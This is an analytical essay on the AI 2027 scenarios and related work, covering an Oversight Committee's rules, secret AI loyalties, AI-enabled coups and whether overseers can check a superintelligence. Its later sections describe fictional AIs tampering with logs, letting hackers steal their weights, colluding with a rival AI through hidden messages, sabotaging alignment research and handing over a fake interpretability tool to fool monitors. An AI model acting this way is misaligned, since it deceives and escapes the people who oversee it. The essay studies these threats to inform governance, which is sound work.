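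Buterin would see this as a reason not to build such an arrangement. He thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, and that nobody could stop a dominant AI that turned out to be misaligned. He therefore considers a single dominant AI project dangerous and wants the technology to spread enough to keep a balance of power.

He also says his case gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives, and he expects it later than 2027. Air filters, sensors and secure hardware take years to install, so if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as it does in the story, most of these defences won't be in place.

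### Three companies one month apart

In the follow-up scenario, OpenBrain's two close competitors are called NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The story still ends up with an Oversight Committee.

Competition first changes what the public knows, because the companies need money and release powerful models early. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four intensive-care patients die. Congress then requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing. When the Agent-4 memo leaks in October, the government is better prepared and has another advanced AI to consult. It orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs, but the White House decides Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

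By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the Chinese project moves ahead. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph. He then puts a committee of company leaders and government employees in charge of the merged company. So having three close competitors doesn't prevent a merger, but it lets the government merge everyone into the company whose AI looks most trustworthy.

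This committee is slightly more open than the original. The United States offers limited voting seats to its closest allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and France. These allies can vote on certain high-stakes decisions, such as anything that might give America a decisive advantage in a global conflict, but the American members decide most day-to-day matters alone.

But the committee controls only one of the powerful AIs. Agent-4 publishes its own weights (the files needed to run it), and more than a dozen countries start using it. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China, the AIs negotiate a settlement. China's AI gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Humans keep Earth, eventually under a US-led world government.

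The follow-up argues that close competition makes companies more reluctant to slow down, but that early releases alert the public and having more companies raises the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI. The good outcome depends on that last point, and its author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

The follow-up also seems to assume that a small lead matters less than Alexander suggests. If a one-month lead in September 2027 amounts to four years of research, as the original scenario's arithmetic implies, Elara-3 should be badly outclassed by Agent-4. In the follow-up, Elara-3 can still test Agent-4 and argue its case, partly because what it argues is true.

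Gatlen doubts that unequal AIs could make such deals, because a weaker AI can't easily check whether a stronger one is cheating when they design a successor together. He suggests they might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight would leave the stronger AI in charge 40% of the time and the weaker 10%, and destroy both the other 50%. A lottery with odds of 80 to 20 would double each AI's chances. But someone would have to make sure the loser was deleted, and he has no solution to that.

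Kokotajlo, commenting on the follow-up, finds its sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He says the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. He still takes the scenario seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, vary the same assumption more widely. They wrote five scenarios with two endings each. The web version, *The future of AI*, sorts the scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread among competitors. Three of the scenarios show how much the distribution of control can differ.

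| Scenario | Ending | Who has the leading AI | Who holds control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | A Bright Winter | Many companies, with cheap models that run on phones | Nobody in particular |
| Plateau | Decentralised Mayhem | One company, which an open-weight competitor matches within four months | Nobody; criminals use uncensored copies and governments try to catch up |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy | Three American companies | The companies, under growing political pressure |
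| Big AI | Silicon Blackmail | The same three companies | The companies, which governments can't afford to lose |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia | A few licensed companies | Treaty countries, through licences and inspections |
| Diplomacy | Unstable Pause | American and Chinese companies | Two rival governments whose cooperation breaks down |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. In Decentralised Mayhem, the company that releases one builds in protections against misuse, but a research group removes them within months and nobody can recall the copies. No committee could control AI in that world, because anyone could run the unprotected model, including people who would misuse it.

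Big AI warns against treating a close race as a safeguard. Three companies stay level, partly because researchers move between them and take secrets with them, and by mid-2027 they hold about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. In the Silicon Blackmail ending, the three coordinate. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, they warn that they may cut service quality or leave, and after months of negotiation the EU weakens its plans. They later use similar threats against American states. Elections continue, but politicians avoid laws that the companies dislike.

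The three all have an interest in weaker rules, so competition among them doesn't protect the EU here. The executives on the Oversight Committee could also have a common interest like this, even if their companies had never merged.

None of these three companies has a superintelligence, and their AI speeds up research by only about 50% early in the scenario. Big AI therefore shows that a few companies could gain a great deal of power without an intelligence explosion, but it can't settle whether Alexander is right about one. The Centre for Future Generations adds that chip suppliers and data-centre owners may gain power as well as model developers, so the company with the best AI might still depend on others.

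### Why close public scores don't settle the question

At the start of 2026, the leading American companies looked closer together than those in AI 2027. A reader of the follow-up scenario counted four or five at the frontier: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and possibly Meta. This is some evidence against one company leading by three to nine months. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AIs do most of the research.

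Outsiders compare released models, but control depends on what companies have internally. In AI 2027, for example, the trailing American companies release AIs in early July 2027 that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain's newest public models are still versions of Agent-1, so someone comparing public products might conclude that it had fallen behind. Internally, it is running hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 and doing research at ten times the normal speed. It then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper, weaker version that easily beats the other companies' AIs.

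The size of this hidden gap depends on commercial pressure. In the follow-up, competition forces companies to release their models sooner. In Özcan and colleagues' Diplomacy scenario, the gap widens from late 2025 because companies do their own research with models that lack safety restrictions and sell less capable models to the public.

Two companies with equally good models can also improve at different speeds. Suppose they start level, and AI doubles one company's rate of progress and raises the other's to 1.5 times the old rate. After six months, the first has made twelve months of ordinary progress and the second nine. The second would need another two months to reach the level the first is at now. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is too uncertain to rule such a difference in or out.

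Competitors may also find it harder to keep up once AIs make most of the discoveries. Companies have stayed close by hiring each other's staff, studying released models and reading papers, but a company whose research is mostly done by AIs can keep its best model private and has fewer people who could leave with its secrets. But computing power limits how many experiments even a very good AI can run, so a company with slightly worse AI and many more chips might overtake the leader. To judge whether one project was pulling away, outsiders would need to know how much AI speeds up research inside each company, how much computing power each devotes to that research, and how quickly its discoveries leak.

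## The committee's rules for commanding the AI

If one project gets far enough ahead, it matters a great deal who can give its AI orders. Even a fully aligned AI needs to know whose orders to follow. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's vaguely worded Spec seems, in November 2027, to imply a chain of command with the company's leaders at the top. The officials who now share control of the project have reason to object, and so do the executives whose companies the President has just merged into it.

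The committee responds with four rules, which appear only in AI 2027's slowdown ending. The full committee must approve any changes to the Spec. AIs must not help make unapproved changes to the goals of future AIs. The committee's orders outrank those of individual leaders. Every member can read the logs of how the others use the AI.

### Reasons to move first

By the time the committee adopts these rules, a few of the people in charge are fantasising about taking over the world, though they don't put it that way, even to themselves. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest what an executive might think instead: the longer we wait, the more likely the President is to decree that the AIs be loyal to him personally, so we have to act first and figure out the rest later. The President might think that the AIs are getting smarter every day under a chief executive nobody voted for, and plan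 to start with an executive order to reassert democratic authority and look for a longer-term solution afterwards.

Each could be right about the other, and each one's plan gives the other a reason to hurry. A sincere executive and a power-hungry one could also give the same explanation, so their colleagues would learn little from it.

People at real AI companies have worried about this for years. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an email from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AI dictatorship, so its own structure shouldn't let anyone become a dictator simply by deciding to. That standard is demanding because it depends on what people could do with their position, however well they intend to behave.

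In AI 2027, nobody tries to seize power in November. Some of the people who could don't want to. Others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AIs would betray them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment team that is trying to save their lives. The most power-hungry decide to wait for a better opportunity. This is a good time to agree on rules, because everyone fears everyone else and nobody is yet sure of winning.

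### Secret loyalties

An AI has a secret loyalty if it secretly serves one person or small group while appearing to serve the people it officially answers to. The AI Futures Project imagines a few executives and members of the security team giving AIs such a loyalty. The AIs would keep claiming to obey the company and the government, which would both come to rely on them for everything, including the army.

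Ordinary conspirators have to keep recruiting people, and any recruit might talk. With secretly loyal AIs, a handful of people would need to deceive their colleagues only once, because the AIs could then build the same loyalty into their successors. They could do this without winning a committee vote or holding any particular office, as long as they had access to the project and their colleagues didn't check what they were doing.

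If the Spec tells AIs to follow the chief executive's orders, he could also use that formal authority to have them make the next generation of AIs secretly obedient to him. The AI Futures Project thinks this would probably be legal. It compares the move to an executive changing an institution's hiring process to select for loyalists, except that AIs could be more consistently loyal than any human. The AIs could also do this on a server that few or no people are watching closely.

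To give an AI a secret loyalty, conspirators must be able to instill the goals they want reliably enough to stake their lives on it, while everyone else remains unable to tell what goals the AI has. These requirements are in some tension, because if inspectors can't tell, the conspirators can't easily be sure either. In the slowdown ending, the alignment team can read the reasoning of the new model, Safer-1, which makes both secret loyalties and the AI's own plots harder to hide.

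### Approving changes to the Spec

One rule lets OpenBrain change the Spec only with sign-off from the full Oversight Committee, which by then has ten to twenty members. This stops a chief executive from quietly putting himself at the top of the chain of command. Engineers told to edit the Spec previously had no good way of knowing whether the person instructing them had the authority, and the rule lets them ask to see the committee's approval.

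It's less clear what counts as a change to the Spec. In May 2028, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4, its superintelligence, to the public with secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. AI 2027 doesn't mention whether the committee approved these instructions or had to. An instruction added to one release can affect what millions of people hear from the AI without changing the Spec's text.

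The rule also doesn't require the committee to publish anything. In the real world, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists these documents among five categories of information that AI companies should disclose, and calls current disclosure about AI development minimal. Publishing the Spec would let outsiders notice if the President's name appeared in it. It would not have revealed the instructions for Safer-4's public release unless the committee had to publish those too.

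The Spec affects much more than the current model, because each generation of AIs helps design the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, a generation with the power to shape all later ones as it pleases. In March 2028, the committee discusses whether to rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally. The members ask whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself becoming too power-hungry. They mostly avoid answering because they have more urgent things to do.

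### Refusing to change other AIs' goals

The revised Spec forbids AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. This prevents people with formal power from using it to give AIs secret loyalties, at least if they act alone. If the chief executive asks the AIs to make their successors loyal to him, they should refuse. He would then have to find people who could still do the work themselves without anyone noticing.

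The word "unapproved" limits this protection. If the committee approved a change that made future AIs loyal to a faction of its own members, the rule would not require the AIs to refuse.

AI 2027 states that an AI shouldn't help with such a request, but doesn't state that the AI has to report it. A conspirator who is refused could try again with a more innocent description of the task. The rule also restrains only an AI that has actually adopted the Spec. When the committee writes the rule, OpenBrain is using Safer-1, which is still misaligned. The first aligned model, Safer-2, arrives in January 2028.

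The biggest change to any AI's goals in the slowdown ending comes from a treaty. In July 2028, Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart agree to design a new AI together, called Consensus-1. Its overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two countries then start replacing their chips with ones that run only treaty-compliant AIs. Safer-4 reports its negotiations accurately to the White House, and the United States agrees. But AI 2027 doesn't mention the full committee signing off, although the new AI would be free to disobey the committee on anything the treaty covered. If the President's agreement was enough, the committee's approval process already had an exception for the most important case.

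### Whose orders come first

According to a footnote in AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee also writes into the Spec whose orders take priority. Orders from project leaders override orders from other people in the project, and orders formally approved by the committee override those from individual leaders. A chief executive therefore can't override a committee decision by telling the AI to ignore it.

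An individual leader's order stands until the committee formally overrules it, and Safer-4's copies run at about 40 times human speed. If an executive gave an order at nine on Friday evening and the committee cancelled it at nine on Monday morning, each copy would have had the equivalent of 100 days to work on it. The committee could then stop the work but might not be able to undo it.

AI 2027 doesn't specify who counts as a project leader, what the AI should do if two leaders give it contradictory orders, or where the law fits into the ranking. OpenBrain's original Spec included an instruction not to break the law, which may well have survived. But if the committee formally approved something illegal, the AI could not determine from the ranking alone whether to refuse.

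### Open logs

All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can view the logs of all interactions with the models. This is meant to stop members from using superintelligence to plot against each other, though they can still plot without its help. The rule clearly succeeds once in the story, during the 2028 election campaign, when members can't get secret campaign advice from the AI and end up agreeing on equal access for both major parties.

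Keeping such records would not be difficult. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs from experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The committee's rule is unusual because it exposes the people at the top to their rivals. The President asks the AI for advice on geopolitics, and up to ten technology executives and their staffs could read his questions. AI 2027 doesn't mention an exemption for national security, but the President would have a good argument for one, and it could cover nearly anything he wanted to hide.

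Reading the logs is harder. In February 2028, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3, each thinking at 75 times human speed, so every hour they do as much thinking as a person could do in 30 million hours. If the committee had twenty members with ten staff each, each of those 220 people would have more than 130,000 hours of AI thinking to check for every hour they spent reading. Most of it would be AI research, so they could start by searching for the AI's conversations with other members. However, a secret loyalty would probably leave traces in the research, and the members would have to rely on their AI assistants to find them. Those assistants would need to be independent of the AI they were checking.

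The rules also make an exception for consumer data, to protect people's privacy. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this isn't a problem because consumers don't yet have access to the most powerful models. That is true in November 2027 but only partly true after May 2028, when the public gets a version of Safer-4 that is weaker than the original but still superhuman. A committee member could then use a personal account to ask for political advice, or have a friend ask, and the other members would not see the conversation. OpenBrain could train the public version to refuse such requests, but it would have to distinguish a plotter from someone with an ordinary interest in politics.

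### What "full committee" means

The rule on changing the Spec depends on the phrase "full Oversight Committee", which AI 2027 doesn't define. It could mean that every member has to agree, that everyone votes and the majority wins, or just that a few members can't act on behalf of the rest.

AI 2027 is unclear about whether a majority of the committee can command the AIs or each faction can block the other. The October decision on Agent-4 passed 6–4, in September 2028 "enough of the Committee votes" to keep the election fair, and the ending mentions that members who object to a seizure of power could be overruled. These details suggest majority voting. But the ending also suggests that if the committee is split, no side will have the AIs to itself, which makes more sense if each faction can block the other.

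Suppose the committee has ten executives and ten officials and needs unanimity, so every member has a veto. If the officials try to make the AIs loyal to the President, or the executives try to make them loyal to a chief executive, a single member of the other group can stop them. Unfortunately, the committee's most ambitious member can also veto safeguards against the committee's own ambitions. If researchers find that the Spec gives one leader too much authority, that leader can refuse to correct it.

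Under majority rule, eleven votes are enough, so ten officials who do what the President wants need only one executive to join them. They could win that person over with money, a promotion or the return of his old company, and then approve a Spec that puts the President's orders above everyone else's. The committee's rules would give the AIs no reason to refuse, because the change would have gone through the proper process. The nine remaining executives could see this in the logs but couldn't outvote the other eleven members.

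A committee with equal numbers of executives and officials is a fairly favourable case. AI 2027 puts each group at five to ten people and doesn't say they have to be the same size.

| Executives | Officials | Votes for a majority | Executives the officials need | Officials the executives need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | None | 3 |
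| 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | None |

With five executives and ten officials, the officials can control the AIs without persuading anyone, even if two of them defect.

A supermajority would avoid some of the problems of both rules. Suppose again that there are twenty members, and each independently has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible correction to the Spec. Suppose also that the ten officials propose a power grab, and each executive independently has a 10% chance of supporting it. These numbers are illustrative.

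| Votes needed | Chance that the correction passes | Chance that the power grab passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 15 of 20 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 12% | Practically zero |

Real executives would not decide independently, and a President with a superintelligent adviser might be very good at finding five who would help him. A supermajority rule also doesn't help pass a correction that one whole side opposes. If all ten officials vote against a proposed limit on the President's power, it fails whether the rule requires fifteen votes or only eleven.

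AI 2027 requires unanimous sign-off only for changes to the Spec, so the rule might protect less than it seems to. If a simple majority can approve orders, eleven members could leave the Spec alone and order the AI to help them take power. Whether the AI obeyed would depend on which orders the existing Spec required it to refuse. To give each member a veto over a takeover, the committee would have to require unanimity for dangerous orders too, and agree on which orders were dangerous.

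### What the rules leave out

Without a rule for ties, a ten–ten vote on the Spec would presumably mean no change. A tied vote on an order could bring back the advantage of acting first. Only a formally approved committee order outranks an individual leader's, so a tied committee couldn't cancel what a leader had already told the AI to do.

The lack of a procedure for removing members could undermine even a strict voting rule. If eleven members can expel the other nine, they can then pass anything unanimously, so requiring unanimity protects no better than requiring a majority. The AI Futures Project imagines members purging each other in power struggles. The officials are especially vulnerable, since the President can presumably dismiss one who votes against his wishes and appoint another. He would find it harder to overcome an executive's veto, unless he could dismiss executives too.

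Succession could matter as early as the 2028 election. The Vice President wins in November and would take office the following January. The President's seat probably goes with the office, but AI 2027 doesn't confirm this, and the former President might want to stay. Had the opposition won, the new President could have replaced as many as ten members at once. The outgoing officials would have had about ten weeks to change the Spec, knowing they were about to lose their votes.

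In an emergency, waiting for the full committee could be dangerous. OpenBrain is fighting a cyberwar with China, and the AIs on both sides act much faster than a committee can. Someone would need the authority to shut down a data centre immediately if an AI seemed to be escaping. The government and OpenBrain agreed to have a shutdown system in August 2027, but AI 2027 doesn't specify who can use it. It is relatively safe to let one person switch the AI off, but much more dangerous to let one person give it emergency orders, because a leader who wanted to avoid the committee could declare an emergency.

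The largest gap in the rules is the President's position. He both oversees the committee and sits on it, and the other members apparently have no vote on his decision to pursue outright victory over China, which risks nuclear war. He is also commander-in-chief, and could argue that military AIs must obey him regardless of what the committee wants. The ranking of orders puts the committee above any individual leader, but a contract created the committee, while the Constitution gives the President command of the armed forces, so a law-abiding AI might well obey him.

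### The Forethought report on coups

The fullest study of this kind of takeover is *AI-enabled coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson discussed the threat that August in Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The report mainly argues that a coup normally needs many people's cooperation, and that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need. It identifies three risk factors.

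A small group could use AI to seize power in three ways. First, leaders could replace human staff with AIs that are openly loyal to them alone. A general who wants to seize power today needs officers who will follow him, and a President who wants to ignore a court needs officials who will help. With AIs in those jobs, neither would have to persuade anyone. Second, AIs could have secret loyalties. For example, military robots could pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to an AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to build up power until they were ready to take over.

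The committee's rules address these unevenly:

| Risk factor | What the committee's rules do | What they leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs openly loyal to a leader | Rank committee orders above any one leader's | A majority, or the President as commander-in-chief |
| Secret loyalties | Require approval for new goals, and open the logs | Changes that a majority approves, and logs too long to read |
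| Exclusive access | Give every member the same view of how others use the AI | Everyone outside the committee |

The committee arguably worsens the problem of exclusive access. The merger gives one small group the country's only leading AI, and the rules ensure that its members share it fairly among themselves. According to the AI Futures Project's own summary, the superintelligence is aligned to senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity".

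Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against using AI for coups, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for how officials use advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one provider. The Oversight Committee could adopt most of these recommendations, but not the last, because its merger has eliminated the other American providers. If the army, the police and the courts all use AIs from OpenBrain, one successful change to the Spec could affect all of them.

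*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing human-level AI, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. Direct control would remove the company executives' seats on the committee. If every member worked for the President, requiring them all to agree would add very little protection, so it would have to come from Congress, the courts or the AI itself.

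### AIs that follow the law

AI 2027 and the Forethought report both propose training AIs to follow the law, even when the person at the top of the chain of command wants them to break it. The AI Futures Project reasons that if AIs could be aligned to specific people, they could very likely be aligned to the rule of law. Testers could try hard to trick military AIs into helping with a coup, then fix the weaknesses they find. AIs that do AI research could be generally obedient but refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future AIs.

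Refusal is more complicated for an advisory AI, because good political advice is legal. The AI Futures Project suggests setting transparent principles for what advice AIs will give, giving broad groups of people the same capabilities, and allowing the most powerful uses only while many people monitor them with their own AIs. The committee's open logs are a small version of that monitoring, since the full proposal would also give outsiders access.

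Someone determined to take power could find ways around an AI that follows the law. The chief executive's order to make the next AIs loyal to him might not break any law. A President could invent an excuse so that a coup did not look flagrantly illegal, and an AI with only half-hearted training in the law might go along. The executive order in Kokotajlo and Lifland's example would also look like law, at least until a court struck it down. People who controlled the legislature could change the law first, and a law-following AI would then help them.

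In a real constitutional crisis, the AI would have to decide which side was right. The AI Futures Project suggests that it could follow its best interpretation of the law, which might make it the most powerful judge in the country, or stay out of the dispute and leave it to the human military. Staying out seems safer while the human army is still strong enough to settle the matter. Once robots do most of the fighting, the outcome could depend on which side had a few robots that would take part.

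In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Ezra Fisher (2025) calls new laws "necessary but not sufficient" against an executive branch with superintelligence, because legislators and judges couldn't keep up with it. He argues that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse or report them, and that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, but that automation removes those people. He wants legislators and judges to have their own AI so that they can check much more of what the government does, with humans still in charge. He would also design the system on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

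Fisher's argument partly supports law-following AI, since an AI that refuses an illegal order does part of what the soldier used to do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution takes this approach by instructing its models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But soldiers can each decide for themselves, while copies of one AI will tend to make the same decision. They will all refuse if their training was good and all obey if someone corrupted it. Fisher's proposal makes more sense if Congress and the courts get their AI from a different company, or at least control its instructions themselves, but they would do neither under the committee's rules.

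One question in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* is whether a human takeover would mainly take the place of an AI takeover. If AIs seized a country on someone's orders and then handed power to that person, it would be some evidence that alignment was working. One commenter replies that the attempt itself would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it to do the seizing and couldn't easily use other humans to control it at the same time. On this view, an AI that refuses to help with coups also protects people from AIs whose loyalty to the plotters turns out to be false. Its refusal would also benefit plotters on the committee if they weren't certain that their AI was aligned.

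## Whether the members could know what the AI is doing

The committee's rules determine whose orders the AI should follow, but the members also need to know whether it is following those orders. The committee has formal authority if the Spec and the contract entitle it to command the AI. It has actual control only if the AI does what the members intend and they would find out in time if it didn't. In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee loses control while keeping its formal authority. In the slowdown ending it seems to have both, but by April 2028 the members have little evidence that could distinguish being in control from having lost it.

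### Readable reasoning in Safer-1 and Safer-2

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Agent-4 does much of its thinking in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that neither humans nor the older Agent-3 can read, so OpenBrain has to judge it mostly by its behaviour.

After the 6–4 vote to slow down, OpenBrain builds Safer-1 to think in English. The trainers don't reward it for having nice-looking thoughts, because that could teach it to hide the bad ones. In the AI Futures Project's account, paraphrasers also reword the model's reasoning, which scrambles any message hidden in its choice of words. As a further precaution on large tasks, one copy of Safer-1 makes the plan, another explains it and a third carries it out.

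These changes make Safer-1 much less useful. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned because its training is otherwise largely the same, but people would quickly notice any substantial plotting. The committee therefore has its clearest view of what the AI is doing while the AI is still untrustworthy.

AI 2027 is inconsistent about who builds Safer-1. In the main text, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models. In a footnote, OpenBrain has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, because unassisted humans can't keep up with the research and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. If the footnote is right, an AI that had been sabotaging alignment research gets a chance to sabotage its replacement.

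Hundreds of alignment researchers then use Safer-1 as a testbed. They change the training, read the resulting model's thoughts to see which parts of the Spec it has adopted, and try again. After many misaligned models, they produce Safer-2 in January 2028. It is aligned, its thoughts are readable, and it is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), approves of the paraphrasers and of leaving the thoughts untrained. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views and not the institute's, he warns that selecting hard for AIs that seem safe still uses what some researchers call "The Most Forbidden Technique", training an AI against the same signals that people rely on to catch it misbehaving. If researchers discard every model with worrying thoughts, they may end up with a model whose thoughts merely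 don't look worrying.

Suppose OpenBrain tries 100 training methods, of which five work, and the researchers are fooled by 5% of the others. About ten methods will appear to work, and nearly half of those will be failures. If the researchers are fooled by only 1%, about one in six will be a failure. So the paraphrasers could make a big difference, but even a small error rate matters when a company tries many methods and keeps the ones that look best.

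### Letting one AI check the next

OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning with Safer-3, because it needs a more advanced design to stay ahead of China.

| Model | Date | Speed-up of AI research | How people judge whether it is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer-1 | Late 2027 | 20-fold | They read its reasoning |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About 70-fold | They read its reasoning |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200-fold | Safer-2 reads its reasoning, and they read a safety case |
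| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | They read a safety case and test results, mostly by AIs |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In AI 2027, people can't follow Safer-3's thinking, but Safer-2 can, and people have good reason to trust Safer-2. OpenBrain plans to continue this way indefinitely, with each AI overseeing a more powerful successor.

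The AI Futures Project says humans remain important to the process because they don't fully trust the AIs. They read and argue about the experiment reports and safety cases, but AIs do most of the intellectual work and all the coding. By April, almost half a million copies are doing research, while AIs tutor the technical staff at their screens. The safety case for Safer-4 seems sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch an AI working against the company. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, since they would have no way of discovering a mistake until it was too late, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

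How much the tests reveal depends on whether the AIs that wrote them are honest. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. Suppose also that tests written by honest AIs catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, while tests written by dishonest AIs pass every model. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from AI 2027.

| Chance that the tests are honest | Chance that a model is misaligned even though it passed |
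| --- | --- |
| 100% | 9% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 0% | 50% |

In the bottom row, passing the tests gives no evidence that Safer-4 is aligned. The real situation could be worse than the middle rows suggest, because an AI that writes dishonest tests would probably also design a misaligned successor. Testing Safer-4 more often wouldn't help much if the same AIs wrote all the tests.

The committee members are even further from the evidence than the alignment team. They would have to decide which researchers to believe in a field with no settled standards. According to the AI Futures Project, it has been easy for years to find an expert willing to call almost anything safe, especially the expert's own idea. In the story, China's leaders choose an alignment strategy that sounds good to everyone in the room, and it fails. The American committee has better researchers, but its members could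 make a similar mistake.

Committee members also get much of their advice from the AI they are supposed to oversee, and could even use it to prepare for a meeting about whether to trust it. By February, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President consults it on geopolitics. Safer-3 keeps full reports ready on the 100 questions it predicts they are most likely to ask.

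Even so, the members learn about serious dangers from Safer-3. When testers ask for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for a "mirror life" organism, built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, that would probably destroy the biosphere. It is also unsure whether humans might lose control of its successors, and it thinks more time would reduce that risk. The committee's leaders therefore know of a reason to slow down, but the President chooses to race anyway.

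### The treaty of July 2028

The treaty with China shows how much the White House has come to rely on what its AI tells it. At a summit in June, Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2, the new Chinese model, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then propose tests designed by Safer-4, and China has its own older models build and run them. The results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that the tests may have been sabotaged by DeepCent-2, which has effectively been running security at China's data centres, but they can't prove that either.

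In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits it doesn't care about China and offers to betray the country. The AI Futures Project suggests DeepCent-2 might hide the offer in its public writing, using euphemisms that Safer-4 would understand. Humans would have to rely on Safer-4 to tell them what the messages meant.

The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 replace China's government with an American puppet state in return for a few per cent more. They also write a public decoy treaty that gives both countries practically everything they want. Consensus-1, the AI they design together to enforce the decoy, will also secretly enforce the real bargain.

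DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, and the United States agrees to the real bargain. American leaders have formal authority over the decision, but they know about the bargain only because Safer-4 is honest.

The committee's members would have a hard time checking what the AI is doing. They can read the logs of everyone's interactions with it, but they couldn't use the logs to check whether Safer-4 had translated the hidden messages correctly. They could ask Safer-2, which is less likely to be deceiving them but also less able to understand what Safer-4 is doing. Lie detectors might help with human officials, but China wouldn't trust detectors built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged China's own. If Safer-4 were misaligned, it could have given the White House the same account, except that it would falsely present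 itself as the loyal party.

In the race ending, the two countries' AIs propose a similar treaty in 2029 and design their own Consensus-1, and America replaces its chips under international monitoring. Both AIs are misaligned, and they deceive both governments. The inspectors can confirm which AI runs on the chips without learning its goals.

In the slowdown ending, the new chips are still a minority in October 2028, so the committee has at least a couple of months to stop the replacement fairly easily. Once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, anyone who wanted to break the treaty and attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against the AIs upholding it. The members would need to discover any deception before the new chips become the majority.

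### How the committee loses control in the race ending

In AI 2027, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. The company still uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to watch for trouble, but the first two are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and it is hard to justify paying more for a less capable model. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. Humans can still read all the code but can't understand it.

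In the slowdown ending, researchers discover that Agent-4 has secretly worked out most of how to read an AI's internal thoughts. In the race ending, nobody discovers this, and Agent-5 gives OpenBrain a fake tool for reading them. The tool returns the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also knows what evidence would make the committee stop and what would make it more trusting, and arranges what the members see accordingly. The AI Futures Project doesn't think this persuasion would be very difficult, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since.

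In AI 2027, the committee loses control without voting to give it up. In December, the humans could probably still switch Agent-5 off, so it avoids an open coup. The members see no reason to switch it off. In mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities nearly always follow its recommendations.

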